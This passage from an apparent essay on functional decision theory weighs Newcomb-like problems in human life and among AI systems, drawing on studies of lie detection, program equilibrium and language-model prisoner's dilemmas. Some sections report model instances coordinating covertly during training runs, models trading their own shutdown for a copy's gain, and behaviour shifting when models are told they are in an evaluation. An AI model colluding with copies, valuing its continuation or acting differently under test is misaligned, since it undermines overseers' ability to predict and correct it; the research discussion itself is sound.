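He offers a job interview as a case where it does. The interviewer forms an impression from the candidate's demeanour, which is either confident or shy. The candidate then acts boldly or timidly. A confident candidate gets the job, worth $100,000, however she acts. A shy one doesn't get it, and if she acts boldly she is also laughed at, which costs her $10.

| | Confident demeanour | Shy demeanour |
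|---|---|---|
| acts boldly | $100,000 | −$10 |
| acts timidly | $100,000 | $0 |

A CDT candidate who can't tell what impression she has made acts timidly, because doing so is never worse and sometimes $10 better. But Soares adds that people who know they will be timid look shy, while people who know they will be bold look confident. The CDT candidate can foresee her own reasoning, so she walks in looking shy and doesn't get the job.

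An FDT candidate supposes that her decision function returns "bold" and that her demeanour changes to match. Even if she would otherwise be certain to look shy, boldness is the better choice when her demeanour follows her decision in more than about one case in 10,000. The threshold is so low because Soares assigned ridicule a very small dollar cost. If being laughed at cost her $5,000, her demeanour would have to follow her decision in nearly 5% of cases.

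### The tickle defence in the interview

DiGiovanni (2023) rejects this reading of everyday life in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He describes himself as very sympathetic to taking one box in the standard Newcomb's problem. But he counts a problem as Newcomb-like only if the non-causal link between act and payoff is strong enough to affect what the agent should do, and he thinks Soares's examples fail that test. He relies mainly on the tickle defence, which Eells first used on the smoking lesion.

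To see how the defence works in the interview, suppose that half of all candidates are nervous and half are calm. Suppose also that nervous people look shy 80% of the time and act timidly 80% of the time, while for calm people both figures are 20%. Nerves are the only connection between how people look and how they act.

1. Among candidates in general, 68% of those who act timidly look shy, compared with 32% of those who act boldly. To somebody who knows nothing else about herself, boldness seems to be worth about $36,000.
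2. The correlation exists only because nerves affect both things.
3. A candidate in the waiting room can feel whether she is nervous. Suppose she is.
4. Her chance of looking shy is then 80% whether she goes on to act timidly or boldly, so her act gives her no further news about her demeanour.
5. Acting timidly is worth $20,000 to her and acting boldly $19,992. EDT now agrees with CDT that she should be timid.

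DiGiovanni adds that a candidate who acts boldly because of a decision theory argument is unlike the people who produced the correlation. If she already looks shy, she can't retroactively change that by being bold.

DiGiovanni agrees with Soares that the interviewee should resolve beforehand to be bold, but he thinks the benefit is causal, because the resolution makes her more confident and the interviewer notices. Soares grants that a CDT agent who knew about the interview would commit herself to boldness, but says that she would then have to use something other than causal reasoning during the interview. DiGiovanni calls this misleading, because once she has committed herself she no longer has the option of being timid. The same doubt arises here as with the resolute gym-goer, since someone who has only made up her mind may still have the other option.

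DiGiovanni gives similar explanations of Soares's other examples. A poker player who controls her face is causally manipulating the signals she sends. Someone who seriously considers cheating a friend may show it in her expression because the thought causes the expression. One reader replied that trying to look like a poker player who won't fold isn't quite the same as being one. He answered that being a certain kind of person is a habit, which people build up over time and which causally affects how others treat them.

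His explanation of the interview seems right as far as it goes. In Soares's story, a candidate looks shy because she knows she will be timid, so she must have thought about the interview in advance. But anyone who does that can also resolve not to be timid, so a sensible CDT agent has a causal remedy for the leak. To show that people need FDT, its supporters have to find leaks that the agent doesn't know about in time to make such a resolution.

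### When people don't know their own inclinations

The tickle defence requires a lot of self-knowledge. DiGiovanni says in a footnote that the candidate surely can't observe the causes of her decision perfectly, but he finds it plausible that she can observe them well enough to remove any non-causal effect large enough to matter.

With Soares's payoffs, that is a demanding standard. If the candidate is 90% sure that she is nervous, her act is still evidence about whether she is. Her probability of looking shy is 78% if she finds herself acting timidly and 62% if she finds herself acting boldly. An EDT agent would value that difference at about $17,000, compared with a cost of a few dollars. At 99.9% certainty, the difference is still worth over $200. She would have to be about 99.996% sure of her own state before EDT advised her to be timid. If being laughed at cost $5,000 instead, 99% certainty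 would be enough. The defence is therefore weakest where a small sacrifice might bring a large reward, as in the best-known versions of Newcomb's problem.

People can also be badly wrong about themselves. Soares knows at least two people who can't hold down a job and blame bad luck. Each time they let somebody down, they believe they are taking the best option available and that only a sucker would do otherwise. Neither can seem reliable while acting unreliably. The tickle defence doesn't help them, because the people around them can see something that they can't.

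This is a good reply on behalf of EDT, but it isn't enough for FDT. If the candidate's nerves are a fixed trait, like the lesion, they would have been the same whatever her decision function returned, and an FDT agent will be timid however little she knows about herself. FDT recommends boldness only if her face reveals the decision her reasoning is leading to. That could happen without her noticing, as when someone thinks she is undecided about an offer but her friend can tell she will accept it. The two unreliable people may also have a simpler problem, which is that employers can hear about their past conduct. A CDT agent who wanted to keep a job would take account of that too.

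### Gauthier's translucent people

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on the idea that people partly reveal their dispositions to others. He called people translucent, rather than transparent or opaque, because others can't see their dispositions with certainty but can do better than guess.

Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits her most at each moment, even if that means breaking an agreement. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people she takes to be like herself, and otherwise protects herself. The straightforward maximiser would do better if everyone were opaque, so that nobody could see anyone else's disposition, but the constrained maximiser would do better if everyone were transparent, because only she would find partners.

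For people in between, the answer depends on how well they recognise one another. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get $2 if they cooperate and $1 if they don't, and a lone defector gets $3 while her partner gets nothing. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. Measured against the $1 that everybody gets without cooperation, the expected payoffs are

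- for a constrained maximiser: $1 + r × p × $1 − (1 − r) × q × $1
- for a straightforward maximiser: $1 + r × q × $2.

Constraint is advantageous when p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r, where p is the chance that two constrained people succeed in cooperating, q is the chance that a cheat fools a constrained person, and r is the constrained share of the population. If half the population is constrained, p has to be more than three times q. Even if nearly everyone is constrained, p has to be more than twice q.

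Gauthier went on to argue that if the disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it, a step Parfit rejected. But Gauthier's formula is useful whichever of them is right, because it shows that being somewhat readable is not enough to make constraint beneficial. If p were 60% and q were 40%, the ratio would be 1.5, and constraint would not benefit an agent in any population.

### Strangers predicting strangers

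The economist Robert Frank proposed that people might be translucent because emotions such as sympathy, which move them to cooperate, also produce outward signs that are hard to fake. In 1993 he, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can use such signs. Ninety-nine students met in groups of three and talked for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. The game had the same payoffs as the example above. The students could make promises, but nobody could enforce them. Each student then privately chose how to play with each of the other two and predicted what each would do. The 198 predictions were right more often than chance would explain.

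Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with two later ones by other researchers and three of their own. In all, about 700 people talked for 10 to 30 minutes and then made nearly 1,400 predictions. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner went on to cooperate as when the partner defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). If players judged cooperators and defectors equally well, that would make them right about 60% of the time (range 54% to 65%).

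The six results varied widely. One of the new studies found no ability to predict, and the one with the best predictions was the only one in which players knew that their partners would learn what they had done. The analysis left out people who announced that they would defect. Including them would have raised the accuracy, because their partners always believed them, but an announcement is an ordinary causal signal.

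An accuracy of 60% would be too low for cooperation to earn more than defection in these games. Suppose a partner cooperates exactly when she predicts that the agent will. With the payoffs Frank and his colleagues used, cooperating would earn the agent 0.6 × $2 = $1.20 on average, and defecting would earn 0.4 × $3 + 0.6 × $1 = $1.80. For cooperating to earn more, the partner would have to be right more than 75% of the time. The threshold is the same in three of the other studies and 84% in the remaining two.

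In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) changed one feature of the design by not telling the students before they talked that a game would follow. The 105 students also talked in groups of three, for 10 minutes. Afterwards they guessed right in 109 of 206 cases, when chance would have produced 108. About 87% of the guesses matched what the guesser had just done to the same person, so the students seem mostly to have assumed that others would treat them as they treated others. Outsiders who watched the conversations on video did not do significantly better than chance either.

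Manson and colleagues point out that an announced game in which players can make promises tests whether people can detect liars, while an unannounced one tests whether they can detect defectors. This matters for Gauthier's idea, because if dispositions generally showed, they should have shown during small talk. The contrast suggests that people detect an already formed intention or an insincere promise more easily than someone's character. That fits DiGiovanni's account, in which thinking about a betrayal changes the face. Other differences between the experiments, such as the shorter conversations, could also explain part of the gap.

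Faces alone reveal even less. In *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024) showed 300 people photographs of 20 players each, after telling them that half of the players had cooperated. Their guesses were right 50.8% of the time, not significantly better than chance. Evolutionary theory would lead us to expect weak signals because, as Lohse and colleagues note, cheats who were easy to spot would never succeed in exploiting anyone and would gradually disappear.

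Raw accuracy can mislead in these studies. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* (2024), 422 people guessed how each of 94 players had behaved in the first round of a game. Some saw a photograph or a two- or three-second video, and others saw only the player's sex or an identification number. They guessed that 59% of the players had cooperated, but 75% had. Like the predictor Levi described, somebody who always answered "cooperated" would have been right about three quarters of the time without learning anything about any player.

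The same experiment illustrates how people can make informative forecasts without following anyone's reasoning. In the first round, 86% of the women and 61% of the men cooperated, so a guesser who knew only a player's sex could do somewhat better than chance. But the player's sex would have been the same whatever their decision function returned. The four groups of guessers saw different things, so the researchers could test how much a player's sex, a photograph and a video each added to accuracy. That comparison can't show whether any accuracy gained from seeing a player's face depended on how the player was deciding.

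### Detecting lies

Parfit's driver has to decide whether a promise is sincere, which is closer to detecting lies than to predicting moves in a game. Psychologists have studied lie detection far more thoroughly. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 206 documents, in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, believing 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies.

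In a second meta-analysis, in 2008, the same two psychologists looked for people who were exceptionally good at detecting lies. After allowing for measurement error, they found that people hardly differed in this ability, and that the best judges did no better than luck would explain. So there is no sign that any ordinary driver could detect lies with 99% accuracy.

The driver may not need to be that good. Suppose drivers believe sincere promises 61% of the time and insincere ones 53% of the time, and give a lift to everyone they believe. A hitchhiker who would really pay then gets a lift in eight more cases out of every hundred than one who wouldn't, and pays the fare in 61 cases out of a hundred. Being the paying kind is better if

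0.08 × (value of the lift) > 0.61 × (fare),

which means that the lift has to be worth more than about 7.6 times the fare. In Parfit's original story the alternative is a night in the desert, and many people would pay far more than an eighth of what avoiding that is worth to them. With the stakes Yudkowsky and Soares chose, where the lift is worth 1,000 times the fare, ordinary human judgment is easily good enough.

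This estimate assumes that the laboratory figures apply to promises made in the desert. In most experiments the speakers have little to lose, and they are usually lying about facts or opinions, not about what they will do later. The estimate also assumes that whatever makes insincere promises slightly less convincing depends on the speaker's decision not to pay. That is more plausible here than in the case of a photograph, because a hitchhiker who knows she won't pay has something to hide, unlike one who has decided to pay.

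### How the measurements compare with the thresholds

For choices structured like Newcomb's problem, the table shows how large the prize must be relative to the sacrifice at each of these accuracies. The figures are based on the generous assumption that all of the judges' accuracy comes from tracking how the agent decides.

| What people judged | Accuracy | Tracking share at most | Prize must exceed the sacrifice by a factor of |
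|---|---|---|---|
| Partners, after a talk before an announced game | about 60% | 0.19 | 5 |
| Lies and truths | 54% | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| Photographs of players | 50.8% | 0.016 | about 60 |
| Partners, after small talk | no better than chance | about 0 | no prize is large enough |

People therefore face predictors that are accurate enough to matter for some choices. Someone who can win a trusting business partner by giving up a tenth of what the partnership is worth has reason, according to FDT, to be trustworthy even if she will never deal with that partner again, provided they have talked about the deal first. If she would have to give up a third, the measured accuracy is too low to give her that reason. This evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in Soares's title, and it covers only strangers. Sparks and colleagues found that acquaintances predicted each other perfectly in one experiment,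 which included very few of them, but did no better than chance in another.

Friends and colleagues probably predict each other better than strangers do, largely because they remember each other's past behavior. But they will also remember what an agent does now, which gives a CDT agent good reason not to betray their trust. So the better a predictor knows the agent, the harder it is to find a choice on which CDT and FDT disagree.

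### Believing that an AI has predicted the choice

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave people a real Newcomb's problem, with $1 in box A and $3 or nothing in box B. Participants read that the predictor was an AI system, except for a control group, who read that a random device had decided what was in box B. The four studies had 1,305 participants in all.

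In the first study, 41% of the people who believed they faced an AI took only box B, compared with 26% of the control group. In the second, 45% of those who had only read about the AI and 42% of those who had chatted with it first took only box B, compared with 15% of the control groups. Across the two studies, the AI story multiplied the odds of taking only box B, and so giving up the sure dollar, by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

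A third study used imaginary situations instead of money. In one, a company has decided whether to offer a candidate a job based on a prediction of whether she will go to interviews elsewhere. The decision is final, and another company has just invited her to an interview. Across three such stories, people chose the equivalent of taking one box in 27% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had.

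None of these studies involved real prediction. In the first, the program filled box B for everybody. In the second, the chatbot asked about a recent expensive purchase and attitudes to luck, and was instructed to end by telling the participant that it knew what she would do next, but its questions had no effect on the box. The tracking share was zero, so everyone who took one box lost a dollar. The results show that many people will act as though an AI system can predict them when their only evidence is being told that it has. They give no evidence that AI systems can predict people.

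The studies also don't show that these people were following FDT. An EDT agent would have made the same choices, and the participants' beliefs don't fit either theory very well. With prizes of $1 and $3, taking one box is the better choice only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. In the second study, participants who faced the AI put its accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, taking one box is worth $1.86 on average and taking both is worth $2.14. Those who took one box did not rate the AI's accuracy significantly higher than those who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they treated their own choice as a sign of what the AI had predicted, though their statistical model did not establish that the AI story made people more likely to reason that way.

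Some participants may have been confused. Several explained that they expected the AI to predict a cautious choice, so they did the opposite and took only box B. But box B would have been empty if the AI had predicted that they would take both boxes. In the control groups, between 15% and 26% of people gave up a dollar even though they faced a random device, which no decision theory recommends.

In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and both boxes for the other half. People in the second group gradually learned to take both boxes, although 31% still took only box B in the final round, after it had been empty in all four earlier rounds. Because of that learning, the AI's overall accuracy rose from 51% to 59%, even though none of its predictions depended on the person it was about. That is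 about as high as the estimate for people who had talked face to face.

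## Whether AI systems make such predictors real

People predict one another badly partly because they can't inspect each other's thinking. Software is easier to inspect, and anyone with a copy of a program can run it to see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expected AI systems to face Newcomb-like problems often. This could happen when identical copies choose at the same time, when developers run a system before deciding how to treat it, or when programs read each other's code. None of these situations requires a superintelligent predictor. They differ in how closely the forecast follows the agent's decision function and in whether CDT gives worse results.

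### Copies that choose at the same time

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a company can load onto thousands of machines. Two instances with the same weights and the same input compute the same function, so the tracking share is at its maximum. Nobody has to forecast anything, and copying a file takes no intelligence. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that AI agents on opposite sides of a deal already often run on the same model, because users choose among a few of the most capable ones.

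Exact copies are rarer. According to Kundu and colleagues, two agents are exact copies only if they have the same model at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same instructions. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have different instructions, so they give the function different inputs even if their weights match.

Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies with identical inputs can act differently. This weakens the match between their acts without weakening the dependence. Suppose the function returns a probability c of cooperating, and each copy makes its own random draw. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each copy can expect

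3c² + 5c(1 − c) + (1 − c)² = 1 + 3c − c²,

which rises steadily to 3 when c is 1. An FDT agent therefore always cooperates, although two copies with c at one half would have matched only half the time. Agreement can also mislead in the other direction, since two unrelated programs that always defect match every time.

Copies of AI models have already cooperated outside the laboratory. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) discusses incidents in which instances of OpenAI models worked together during training runs, often in ways that lowered an individual instance's chance of success. The models may have learned to care about the group, or each may have seen the others' success as serving its own goals. Being near-duplicates may also have helped them guess where the others would look for messages. But the instances influenced each other causally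 by leaving messages, so the incidents are weak evidence about subjunctive dependence.

### Developers who run the system first

A developer can also arrange for one copy to choose before the other. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to buy supplies and return whatever it doesn't spend. The company runs the agent ten times on a trial purchase and gives it a real budget only if it returns the surplus every time. An agent that cared only about keeping money would be in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker, with the trial runs in place of the driver's judgment. An agent that returns the surplus 90% of the time passes the trial only 35% of the time, while one that returns it 99% of the time passes 90% of the time. The company's forecast closely tracks the agent's decision function, and making it requires only a computer and time to run the trials.

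This works only if the trial resembles the real purchase. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models can behave very differently when a task is reframed, so results in one setting may not predict behavior in another. If the agent's function can return one output for the trial and another for the real purchase, the tracking share falls. An FDT agent also has to decide whether supposing a different output for one input means supposing a different output for the other, the question Schwarz raised in 2018.

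CDT agents might return the surplus too. Neal argued that someone who may be the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to take one box. This argument can be applied without speculating about simulated human minds if the agent is a program that can't tell a trial run from a real purchase and cares what its later copies receive.

Developers can therefore already be predictors of the required kind. It is harder to show that AI systems often face dilemmas. Perrault and Wilder say it isn't clear what current models want. They suggest that experimenters could rely on models' willingness to play along with invented rewards, or train models to want a particular reward. If a model has no goals that conflict with what the developer wants, a test run predicts its behavior but doesn't present it with a Newcomb-like problem.

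### Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004), each player in a game submits a computer program that chooses for her. The programs can read each other's text before choosing. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

Tennenholtz proposed a prisoner's dilemma program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who both submit it get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither has a reason to switch, so they cooperate even though they play only once.

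Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure if all the others were trying to minimize her payoff. These outcomes include mutual cooperation but also lopsided and wasteful ones, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The exact-copy program is fragile, because two programmers who have the same idea but name a variable differently will write programs that defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. The program responds to how its opponent's code is written and ignores what that code would do. By Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, this makes it an unfair opponent, since it can treat two agents with the same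 decision function differently.

### Cooperation through proofs

If each program runs the other to see what it does, each waits for the other to finish and neither ever chooses. Barasz and colleagues, who include Yudkowsky, avoid this loop with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects.

Suppose two programmers write FairBot independently, in different programming languages. It isn't obvious what the programs will do, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their rules. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which says that if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, it can prove S. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.

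1. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so if A has a proof, B is true. Likewise, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each. So if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are both true.
3. Step 2 follows from the two programs' code, so the formal system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can also prove "A and B".
4. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, finds one, and cooperates.

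A practical FairBot would check only proofs up to some maximum length, and the result still holds if that length is large enough. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as FairBot's formal system proves only true statements.

Barasz and colleagues object that FairBot also cooperates with programs that would cooperate whatever FairBot did. Their joking example is a cold virus, which "cooperates" by not making its host sicker, and to which nobody feels obliged to return the favor. To cooperate, their PrudentBot must also be able to prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

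| Program | Against a rewritten copy of itself | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | both defect | defects and gets 5 | both defect |
| FairBot | both cooperate | both cooperate | both defect |
| PrudentBot | both cooperate | defects and gets 5 | both defect |

When FairBot finds a proof, its forecast depends only on what the other program's decision function returns. FairBot doesn't need general intelligence to do this, but it may need a lot of computing power. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial and say that the proof searches might take impossibly long. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) also think full transparency is often unrealistic, but they call partial transparency common.

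Language models can read code without searching for proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner 2025), models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and judged whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, which is now old, judged 88% of the programs correctly when comments and telltale class names were removed, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. These overall figures don't show whether the model judged cooperative and uncooperative programs equally well, which is the same gap that Levi found in Newcomb's problem.

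Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on another model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. The agents could rewrite their programs in each of ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code and the results. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs that responded to the opponent's earlier moves. Rewarding and punishing past moves is an ordinary causal strategy that a CDT agent would also use.

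### The same cooperation by causal means

Barasz and colleagues say that alternatives to CDT inspired their work, and that a prisoner's dilemma with readable code is analogous to Newcomb's problem. But DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that agents can cooperate in this way without rejecting CDT. The other program reads whatever an agent submits, so submitting a conditional program causes the other program to cooperate.

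Suppose a CDT agent thinks the other player has submitted Tennenholtz's program with probability s, and otherwise a program that always cooperates or always defects. If the other player has submitted Tennenholtz's program, she earns 3 by submitting it too and 1 by submitting a program that always defects. Against the other programs, the two choices earn her the same. Submitting Tennenholtz's program therefore earns her 2s more on average, so it is the better choice whenever s is above zero. Tennenholtz's proof uses the standard equilibrium concept of game theory and does not rely on logical dependence.

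Experiments with other kinds of conditional agreement fit this argument. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a comparison in which six language models made more than 50,000 decisions. On a scale where 0 means that everybody defects and 1 means full cooperation, the models averaged 0.072 with no special arrangement, 0.801 when they could sign contracts that transferred payoffs according to what each player did, and 0.695 when they could delegate to a mediator that took account of who else had delegated. These arrangements change what an agent's choice causes, so an agent can benefit from them without following FDT. Program equilibrium therefore isn't by itself a reason to prefer FDT.

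### Agents with no chance to commit

DiGiovanni grants that a CDT agent will defect if it is put without warning into a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where it can only cooperate or defect. An FDT agent facing its own copy will cooperate. None of the causal remedies removes this disagreement, and such a case is easier to imagine for software than for people, because someone can copy a program without telling it.

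The timing of the copying matters to a CDT agent. If it learns that somebody will copy it tomorrow and make the copies play, it has reason to resolve now to cooperate, since both copies will inherit the resolution. If the copying took place yesterday, a resolution made today binds only one of the two, so the agent sees no benefit in it. The copies are equally alike in both cases, and FDT recommends cooperating in both.

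One reader of DiGiovanni's essay argued that if CDT agents keep modifying themselves to act like FDT agents, then CDT is losing the competition. DiGiovanni replied that such commitments are worthwhile only when they influence someone else's behavior. Agents that also paid in a counterfactual mugging they had no chance to prepare for would lose money, so he expects selection to work against them. His reply seems right about the mugging but not about copies. Two copies that cooperate get 3 each, while two that defect get 1, so a process that favors whole families of copies would favor cooperation among them.

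Training may have the opposite effect if it rewards individual acts. DiGiovanni cites an example from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, in which an agent plays against an opponent that tries to imitate it. The agent sometimes defects at random to learn. These defections earn more reward because the opponent can't foresee them, so the agent learns to defect all the time. DiGiovanni also cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about a common class of reinforcement learning methods, in which a program learns how much reward to expect from each act. Under some assumptions, these methods can only settle on policies that still look best to an agent who knows she is following them. In Newcomb's problem, such a policy takes both boxes.

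Even a developer who follows causal decision theory has reason to train a system to cooperate with its copies if she wants them to do well together, because the training affects all of them. But as Parfit argued, a disposition can be useful even if acting on it is irrational, so the benefits of this training don't show that the system's own choice to cooperate is rational.

DiGiovanni also doubts that systems from different developers would be alike enough for FDT to recommend cooperation. Two agents can both follow FDT and still describe the problem differently or notice different evidence. Their decisions then may not depend on each other, so an FDT agent would have no reason to cooperate just because the other agent also follows FDT.

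### Language models told how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. The experimenters told each model to maximize its own points and told it how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They collected ten answers at each percentage.

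When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose, six of the nine went from always defecting to always cooperating, completing the switch between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and tended to reason, as a CDT agent would, that it couldn't control what the other player did. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the stated similarity was 80%, but it went back to defecting at higher similarities.

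The right threshold depends on what a partner does when she doesn't decide the same way as the player. If she defects, cooperating is better once the similarity is above 50%. If she does the opposite of what the player does, the threshold is 75%. Most models that worked through the calculation assumed that she would defect. When Kundu and colleagues added 3 points to what each player gained from the other's cooperation, the first threshold fell to 20%, and three of the models cooperated nearly every time once the similarity reached a level somewhere between 10% and 30%. These models seem to have weighed the payoffs and not just responded to the word "similar".

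But the models were poor at identifying whether the similarity was meaningful. In another version, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, recognized it as noise. Even those two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. No decision theory recommends this, since matching coin tosses are no evidence of how the other agent will choose. The people who took one box because they had read that an AI had predicted them made a similar mistake.

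In an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln that Kundu and colleagues describe, agents learned whether their partner would reach the same conclusion as they did. Cooperation followed this expectation of shared reasoning more than whether the two were the same model, and an FDT agent should make the same distinction. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, observed 276 pairs of models across eight games and found that pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more. That correlation doesn't show that either model's choice depended on the other's.

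Kundu and colleagues also report that Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 linked greater capability with more favorable attitudes toward EDT, a trend that Oesterheld and colleagues had noticed in 2025. This gives little support to FDT in particular, because EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating with a copy. Distinguishing them would require a problem on which they disagree, such as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

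### Whether models cooperate because copies are predictable

A model might cooperate with its copy because it cares about the copy, rather than because of what it expects the copy to do. Perrault and Wilder tried to separate these motives in GPT 5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. In their simulated environment, each model instance earns credits by completing tasks and pays 10 credits a round to keep running. An instance whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. The model chooses between packages of tasks for itself and for another instance. The experimenters describe this other instance as, for example, the model's own continuation, a fork, or a model with different weights.

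The prompts called the other instance either a "continuation" or a "fork" but were otherwise identical, and both said that it duplicated Sol's entire context. Sol often accepted its own shutdown in exchange for 10,000 extra credits for its continuation, but almost never for a fork. Predictability can't explain this, because a copy is equally predictable under either name. Perrault and Wilder interpret the difference as a sign that Sol places more value on whatever it regards as close to itself.

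They then told the models that they were in an evaluation that would run many times under random conditions and measure success by the average number of credits a model obtained. Cooperating with predictable copies should be especially useful in such a setting, but Sol and GLM became less cooperative and mostly took the larger immediate reward for themselves.

Fable, by contrast, valued nearly every other instance's credits as highly as its own in the original setting, but in the repeated evaluation it began to favor its continuation and its fork over other models. Perrault and Wilder would expect this kind of behavior from a model that counts on its copies to choose as it does. A simpler possible explanation is that Fable thought credits earned by its copies would count towards its own score.

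## Whether the rarity of predictors counts against the theory

Critics say that people and AI systems seldom meet a predictor good enough to change what they ought to do. If the critics are right, how much this counts against FDT depends on whether the theory is meant as a standard for which choice is rational in any situation, a guide for people, or a design for artificial agents.

As a standard of rational choice, FDT applies to every possible choice, including those nobody will ever face, so the rarity of predictors doesn't show that it is false. Rarity does make FDT less useful as a guide, because people have little reason to learn it if they almost never meet problems in which following it would improve their choices. An engineer needs to know which problems her system will meet, and these may differ from the ones people meet. Rarity could still weaken the case for FDT as a standard,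 because the main argument for it is that FDT agents end up richer, and they can only profit from predictors they meet.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares measure success by the utility an agent would get on average if she faced a problem repeatedly. They admit that a bad theory can do well by this measure in the right setting. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent chooses whichever act comes first in the alphabet. This is a poor way to choose in most situations, but the theory's followers would prosper if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else.

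They exclude such cases by restricting their claim to fair problems, in which only the agent's behaviour in the problem affects the outcome. They say they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. But they have no formal definition of fairness and describe an obstacle to finding one. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent is always punished, while CDT and EDT agents may not be. The punishment depends only on how each player acts, so the game seems to meet the informal definition of fairness, but it is plainly rigged against FDT.

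Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who faces a copy of herself. They don't know how to find the matching game for every theory and every problem. They also say they don't know whether FDT is the best possible theory, or even how to define "best" formally.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that each theory wins by its own measure. CDT agents get the most utility that their acts can cause, EDT agents choose the acts that are the best news about their utility, and FDT agents get the most utility that depends on their decision algorithms. Choosing the last measure assumes that FDT is right. He adds that if the test is plain average wealth, EDT wins in the smoking lesion problem, because people who don't smoke are healthier on average.

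The smoking example doesn't work. People who refrain are healthier because fewer of them have the lesion, but EDT agents refrain whether they have it or not. Unless the lesion also influences which theory people adopt, EDT agents get cancer as often as everyone else and miss out on the pleasure of smoking. His more general complaint is stronger, since nobody can say who ends up richer without first deciding which agents to compare.

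### How the mix of problems affects the result

If FDT agents do at least as well as other agents in every fair problem and better in some, they will be richer on average, however rare predictors are. But their advantage shrinks as predictors become rarer, and a small advantage can disappear if following FDT takes extra resources or if unfair problems also occur.

In one of the computer simulations in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020), 10,000 agents met in random pairs to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 7 each, two defectors got 4 each, and a lone defector got 10 while her partner got 1. At first, a third of the agents always cooperated, a third followed CDT and so always defected, and a third followed FDT. Before choosing, each agent saw a signal of her partner's type, which was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated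 when the signal indicated another FDT agent and otherwise defected. Their expected payoff in the first generation was 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for cooperators. The program tended to copy agents with high payoffs and remove those with low payoffs, and FDT agents eventually dominated the population.

This result depended on how accurate the signal was. When it was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents saw no benefit in cooperating, so they behaved like CDT agents and spread no faster. They began to win at about 65%. With three types of agent, a random guess would be right a third of the time, so the signal had to be far better than chance, whereas Topper concludes that it only needs to be modestly better.

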